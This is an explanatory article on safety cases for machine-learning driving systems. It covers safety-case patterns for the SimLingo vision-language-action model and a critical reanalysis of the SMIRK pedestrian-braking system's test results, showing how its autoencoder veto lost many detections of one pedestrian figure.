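Some newer systems have no separate detector to make claims about. An end-to-end driving model is a single trained system that turns camera images into a planned path or driving commands. A vision-language-action model also accepts instructions in words and can generate explanations of its actions.

In *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026) built a partial safety case for SimLingo, a vision-language-action model that drives with a camera in the CARLA simulator. They analysed nine situations, such as overtaking or reversing, for what could go wrong if a user gave a dangerous instruction. They also recorded what should happen after a safe instruction, which an ordinary hazard analysis leaves out. From this they developed two reusable argument templates, one for rejecting dangerous instructions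 and one for accepting safe ones.

The top claim is that SimLingo is sufficiently safe to use, but its context restricts the claim to the simulator. A claim about pedestrians would belong under the supporting claim that SimLingo properly processes information from the camera. This supporting claim matters because a model that refuses every dangerous instruction could still fail to notice a pedestrian. The two templates do not develop it, and Yu and colleagues leave perception inconsistencies and uncertainty to future work.

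A safety case for such a model has to replace "the detector finds the pedestrian in time" with "the car slows for the pedestrian in time". This claim is closer to the actual harm and avoids translating a safety requirement into an mAP, but it is harder to test. Developers can run a detector on recorded video and count its misses, but a recording cannot show how the scene would have changed if the car had braked. The tests therefore need real drives or a realistic simulator. When a test fails, it is also hard to tell without boxes whether the model missed the pedestrian or detected the pedestrian and planned badly. Retraining can change perception and planning together, so an update can cast doubt on the evidence for both.

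*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, finds that the public evidence for end-to-end driving models consists mostly of benchmark results and that formal verification is much less developed. It predicts that practical systems will need runtime mechanisms to monitor or constrain the learned planner. *Argus* (2025) describes one that monitors for hazards and takes over from the driving model when necessary. Its fallback uses the intelligent driver model, a conventional formula for following other vehicles. In tests with three end-to-end models, it prevented up to 64% of safety violations, so a safety case that relied on it would still have to account for at least 36%.

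## What happened when a full safety case was built on a YOLO detector?

The stop-sign example ended before anyone installed the model in a vehicle. A Swedish project went further, though only in a simulator. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes SMIRK, the pedestrian braking system whose anomaly detector can reject YOLO's boxes. The team published its complete safety case along with the code, images and test reports. They followed all six stages of AMLAS, the University of York's method, and believe they were the first to do so without its inventors.

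The test tables show which pedestrians the system missed and why, and they support a less favourable verdict than the team's.

### From the radar to the brakes

SMIRK brakes only if four components agree:

1. **Radar.** It tracks objects ahead, and the software calculates each object's time to collision, assuming that nothing changes speed or direction. If this is under 4 seconds, the latest camera image goes to the detector.
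2. **YOLOv5s.** This small single-pass detector, with about 7.5 million weights, looks for a pedestrian in the image.
3. **Anomaly detector.** It rejects the box if the contents look too different from the pedestrians in the training images.
4. **Rule engine.** It applies simple physical rules, such as that pedestrians do not fly.

The car then brakes as hard as it can. If any component rejects a pedestrian detection, the car does not brake for that pedestrian.

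The anomaly detector is an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to rebuild it. SMIRK's version squeezes the contents of the box into 1,024 numbers, about a thirtieth of the original amount. It learned to do this on training images, so it should rebuild familiar things well and unfamiliar things badly. The software compares the original values x with the rebuilt values x′:

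reconstruction error = average of (x − x′)² over all values

SMIRK rejects the box if the error exceeds 0.004. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that corresponds to a typical error of about 6% of the full range. The team set this limit so that the number of rejected validation images roughly matched the number that showed something other than a pedestrian.

A high error means that the image is unfamiliar, but it may still show a person. The safety case depends heavily on the assumption that unfamiliar images do not show people.

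### One road, one pedestrian, fine weather

The team chose a tiny operational design domain (ODD) so that it could finish the whole case. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road through open green fields, on a clear day with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and never more than one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. The requirements do not cover people sitting or lying on the road.

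A hazard analysis identified two dangers. Missing a pedestrian could well be fatal, but the driver can still brake. Braking for something that is not a pedestrian, which the team calls ghost braking, can also be fatal, and the driver cannot counteract it. The team therefore set a much stricter limit on false detections than on misses. This choice is defensible for a driver-assistance system, since a driver without SMIRK would have no automatic braking anyway, but it relies on the driver paying attention, and the operator in Tempe was not.

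There are six performance requirements for the detector and its veto:

- They identify 93% of pedestrians within 80 metres.
- They miss at most 7% within 50 metres.
- They make at most 1 false detection per 1,000 images within 80 metres.
- In 99% of sequences of five successive frames, they miss a pedestrian within 80 metres no more than once.
- They place each pedestrian within 50 cm of the true position.
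- They process at least 10 images per second.

Separate robustness requirements say that SMIRK must identify pedestrians within 50 metres whatever their size, upright pose or appearance.

### Eight figures and five shapes

All the images came from the simulator, ESI Pro-SiVIC. The team recorded each of the eight suitable human figures in its catalogue in 616 scenarios, with different speeds, angles and distances. They used five basic shapes to represent all non-pedestrian objects and recorded each in 20 scenarios. The car with the camera was stationary in all these recordings.

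The team divided the data by figure and shape:

| Data | Pedestrians | Shapes |
|---|---|---|
| Development | man in casual clothes, woman in business casual, man in business clothes | cylinder |
| Internal tests | woman in casual clothes, man in business casual | sphere, cone |
| Verification | woman in business clothes, child, construction worker | cube, pyramid |

A random split of the frames would have been a much easier test, because it would have put nearly identical images of the same person into all three sets. The verification team also came from a different company than the developers.

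The developers trained YOLOv5s from scratch, so its training data included no real people, only three simulated ones. They then chose a confidence threshold of 0.448, which gave 1 false detection per 1,000 images on the validation part of the development data. But on the internal test data, which contained new figures and shapes, the detector made 4.2 false detections per 1,000 images within 80 metres, four times the limit.

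### How the veto turned a failure into a pass

On the verification data, YOLOv5s again failed the limit on false detections, and the veto again brought it below the limit. The last two columns give the results that Borg and colleagues report:

| Requirement | Limit in the results | YOLOv5s alone | With the veto |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrians identified within 80 m | at least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
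| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | at most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Five-frame sequences with two or more misses within 80 m | at most 3% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

The largest position error was 12.8 cm, well within the limit. The percentages in the first two rows are slightly off because the team divided by all images, including those without a pedestrian. Of the pedestrians within 80 metres, YOLOv5s found 99.9% on its own and 98.0% with the veto.

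The veto reduced false detections from 330 to 23. The remaining 23 were boxes that fitted a real pedestrian too loosely, with an IoU below 0.5. Borg and colleagues point out that braking for these would be correct.

The 0.21% rate understates the original problem. Subtracting the pedestrian images from the totals leaves only 708 images of cubes and pyramids within 80 metres, and 306 of the 330 false detections were in these images. By this calculation, YOLOv5s mistook a shape for a pedestrian in 43% of them. The same calculation gives 60% for the cones and spheres in the internal tests.

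The requirement therefore depends on how many pedestrian images are in the test set. With about 2.3 times as many pedestrian images, YOLOv5s would have passed without the veto, while still mistaking 43% of the cubes and pyramids for people. A limit on false detections per encounter with an object would have avoided this.

The veto increased the number of missed pedestrians within 50 metres from 165 to 2,927, almost 18 times as many. (One table lists 2,972, but that is the figure for 80 metres. The number of correct detections lost confirms 2,927.) Average precision within 80 metres fell only slightly, from 99.5% to 98.8%.

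In total, the veto removed 307 false detections and 2,762 correct ones, or about nine correct detections for each false one. This ratio also depends on the mix of images, and a set with more pyramids than pedestrians would favour the veto. A higher confidence threshold might also have met the limit, but the paper does not compare this option with the veto.

### Most of the lost detections were of one man

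The results for men, women and children show whom the veto rejected. The verification data contained only one figure of each kind, so subtracting the rows with the veto from those without it gives the loss for each figure:

| Figure | Correct detections, YOLOv5s alone | With the veto | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman in business clothes | 67,495 | 67,482 | 13 |
| Child | 63,408 | 63,205 | 203 |
| Construction worker | 67,555 | 65,009 | 2,546 |

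The construction worker accounts for 92% of the loss. None of the three figures was in the training data, so that alone can't fully explain the difference. His work clothes probably differed more from what the autoencoder had learned to reconstruct than the others' clothes did. But YOLOv5s itself missed him in only 54 images across all distances, fewer than for the woman.

All the lost detections were within 50 metres. The worker and the woman went through the same scenarios, so each should appear in about 29,000 images at that range. If so, SMIRK missed the worker in about 9% of those images. This exceeds the 7% limit, even though the average across all three pedestrians is well below it. It also seems to conflict with the requirement to identify pedestrians whatever their appearance.

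Borg and colleagues checked one group, children, separately against the limits. They call children the most troublesome group and found that SMIRK met the requirements for them. Children were the hardest group for YOLOv5s, which missed many of them beyond 80 metres. But once the veto was in place, the construction worker was the hardest to detect at close range, with about ten times as many misses as the child.

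The developers had little warning from the internal tests. Based on those two figures, the veto removed only 20 correct detections within 50 metres. Anyone who ended the evaluation there would have concluded that the veto did almost no harm.

The paper also gives two different limits for the fourth requirement. The specification allows two or more misses in at most 1% of five-frame sequences, but the results use a limit of 3%. YOLOv5s alone meets both limits, but adding the veto raises the share to 2.3%, so SMIRK meets only the 3% limit. The paper does not explain the difference and concludes that SMIRK met all the requirements.

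### One rejection lasts for the whole encounter

SMIRK's rule is "once an anomaly, always an anomaly". If the autoencoder rejects an object in one frame, SMIRK ignores that object in all later frames. The rule works in this domain because there is never more than one object to track. It prevents a pyramid from triggering the brakes just because the autoencoder fails to reject it in one of many frames.

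Under the same rule, wrongly rejecting a pedestrian in the first frame is enough to prevent braking, so additional frames don't provide their usual benefit. The miss rate per frame can therefore understate the harm.

The effect depends on speed. At 70 km/h, the time to collision with a pedestrian standing in the road drops below 4 seconds at 78 metres, and the veto rejected no correct detections beyond 50 metres. Below 45 km/h, the first check happens within 50 metres, where all the wrong rejections occurred. The same is true at any speed if someone steps into the car's path at close range, which is when automatic braking matters most.

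Borg and colleagues switched the autoencoder off for objects closer than 10 metres because it could not reliably tell cylinders from pedestrians at that range. They attribute this to a lack of close-up training images. An object that first appears within 10 metres therefore gets no anomaly check. This prevents the autoencoder from wrongly rejecting a nearby pedestrian, but the system then relies on the detector alone, which often misclassifies cubes and pyramids as people.

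### Braking in the simulator

Testing the model on single images cannot show whether a car stops, so the team also tested the whole system. Combining the positions, distances, speeds, angles and pedestrian figures gave 2,430 possible scenarios. The team picked 25 that cover every pair of values, such as a child together with a fast car. It picked another 13 from the 324 possible scenarios with shapes, then repeated all 38 with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values.

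SMIRK began braking in all 25 pedestrian scenarios, in the first frame where the time to collision was below 4 seconds. It never braked for a shape. The slowest detection took 52 milliseconds, about half the time allowed.

The car still hit the pedestrian in two of the 25 scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away, and SMIRK reduced the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 m/s before the collision. In the other, a woman ran towards the car from 20 metres away, and the car slowed only from 16 to 15.99 m/s before hitting her. The team counts both as successes because the requirement is to start braking, and no system can avoid every collision at such short range.

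The second collision needs more explanation. The car and pedestrian would have taken about a second to close the 20 metres between them. In that time, braking at 7 m/s² would have slowed the car to about 9 m/s. Something other than detection, perhaps the brakes or the simulator's timing, must have made the braking almost ineffective.

The set of 25 scenarios is also small. Even if they were a random sample of encounters, 25 successes would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK fails to brake in fewer than about 11% of encounters. The construction worker appears in four of the scenarios, or eight runs counting the randomised repeats. If the veto prevented braking for him in 9% of encounters, SMIRK would still have a 47% chance of passing all eight runs.

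### From the test results to the safety claim

The safety case consists of 34 documents and data sets, linked by one argument for each AMLAS stage. The top claim is that the pedestrian recognition component meets its safety requirements within the ODD. Two branches of the argument cover how the team developed the model and how the model behaves in the car.

Two requirements connect the hazards to the tests. First, SMIRK must identify pedestrians on a collision course. Second, it must reject false detections that do not resemble the training data. The autoencoder is the evidence for the second requirement. If it finds an anomaly, SMIRK leaves the driver in control, which counts as an acceptable response in the safety argument.

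The two requirements conflict when a pedestrian does not resemble the training data. For the construction worker, the "acceptable response" is the hazard that the first requirement should prevent. If the team had written a defeater, or explicit counterargument, about people whom the autoencoder flags as unfamiliar, they would have had to check the veto's effect on each pedestrian figure before accepting the average.

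The verification data also contain too few human figures to support a claim about appearance, with only three people in more than 200,000 images. If each figure counts as one observation, perfect results on all three would show with 95% confidence only that SMIRK has trouble with fewer than 63% of such figures.

RISE, the Swedish research institute that hosts the code, limits the safety case to the parts that involve machine learning. It assumes the rest of the development meets ISO 26262, the standard that covers malfunctions, and offers no assurance for the external software tools. It forbids any use of SMIRK in a real vehicle.

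### What the team learned

Even this minimal system needed a large safety case, and Borg and colleagues expect others to face similar work. They found that AMLAS fits well with the SOTIF standard, which covers the whole system while AMLAS organises the evidence about the model. They were also able to apply both after building a first prototype.

The developers' main warning about simulated data is that it has too little variety in everything other than pedestrians. A real camera records dogs, signposts and shadows whether or not anyone planned for them, while the simulator contains only what someone puts there, and its background barely changes apart from moving clouds. The detector could not tell people from shapes until the developers added images of cylinders to its training data. They do not yet know how to specify enough variety in such images.

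It was also hard to agree on what the test results meant. People new to object detection did not understand why a detected pedestrian could count as a false positive because the box fitted too loosely. The team therefore uses "false positive" only for the detector's boxes and "ghost braking" for what the car does. It recommends training everyone on a project in these definitions.

Choosing between trained models also involves a safety judgement. By default, YOLOv5 ranks them mostly by average precision at strict IoU levels, which rewards tightly fitting boxes. The SMIRK team used only average precision at an IoU of 0.5 because it is easier to interpret. A team could instead choose a criterion that also counts missed detections of particular groups, but it would first have to agree on how much each kind of error matters.

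The autoencoder took several attempts. When it processed the whole image, it looked promising for detecting nightfall or heavy fog, but a cube on the road changed the overall error too little to be detected. It worked best when the software cropped the image to the detector's box and stretched the crop to a standard shape. One autoencoder may therefore not cover both unfamiliar conditions and unfamiliar objects.

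Some obstacles were non-technical. The industrial partners were reluctant to put their names to anything that might suggest liability, so the project largely removed the record of who contributed what. Borg and colleagues accept that this weakens their work. In a real safety case, an assessor would want to know who made each decision and whether they were qualified to make it.

### How much would carry over to a real road?

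The safety case is good evidence that a team can apply AMLAS to a single-pass detector and trace each safety requirement to a test. Its openness is also valuable because outsiders can find problems such as the construction worker. In *SMIRK*, Socha, Borg and Henriksson present the system as a tool for research on testing, verification and requirements, and its flaws are useful for that research.

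The safety case provides very little evidence about how safe such a system would be on a real road. In the simulation, all pedestrians, adults and children alike, have the same radar signature, and every shape has the signature of a simple sphere. The team acknowledges that more realistic signatures might have changed the results. In earlier work, Borg and colleagues found that very similar test runs can produce considerably different results in two simulators.

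The veto has the weakest evidence. It is meant to reject objects that the detector mistakes for people, but the tests cover only four plain geometric shapes. A poster of a person or a clothed mannequin would be much harder to reject, because the autoencoder might reconstruct it as well as it reconstructs a pedestrian. Making the veto sensitive enough to catch such objects would probably also make it reject more people in unusual clothes.

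To handle a second pedestrian, SMIRK would have to be redesigned to match each radar object to the right box and keep track of which ones it had rejected. If it mixed up the two pedestrians, wrongly rejecting one could stop it from braking for the other. The simulated scenes also never place anything between the camera and a pedestrian. The tests for "occluded" pedestrians contain only people cut off by the edge of the image, and even then SMIRK detected only 78% of them with the veto, compared with 84% without it.
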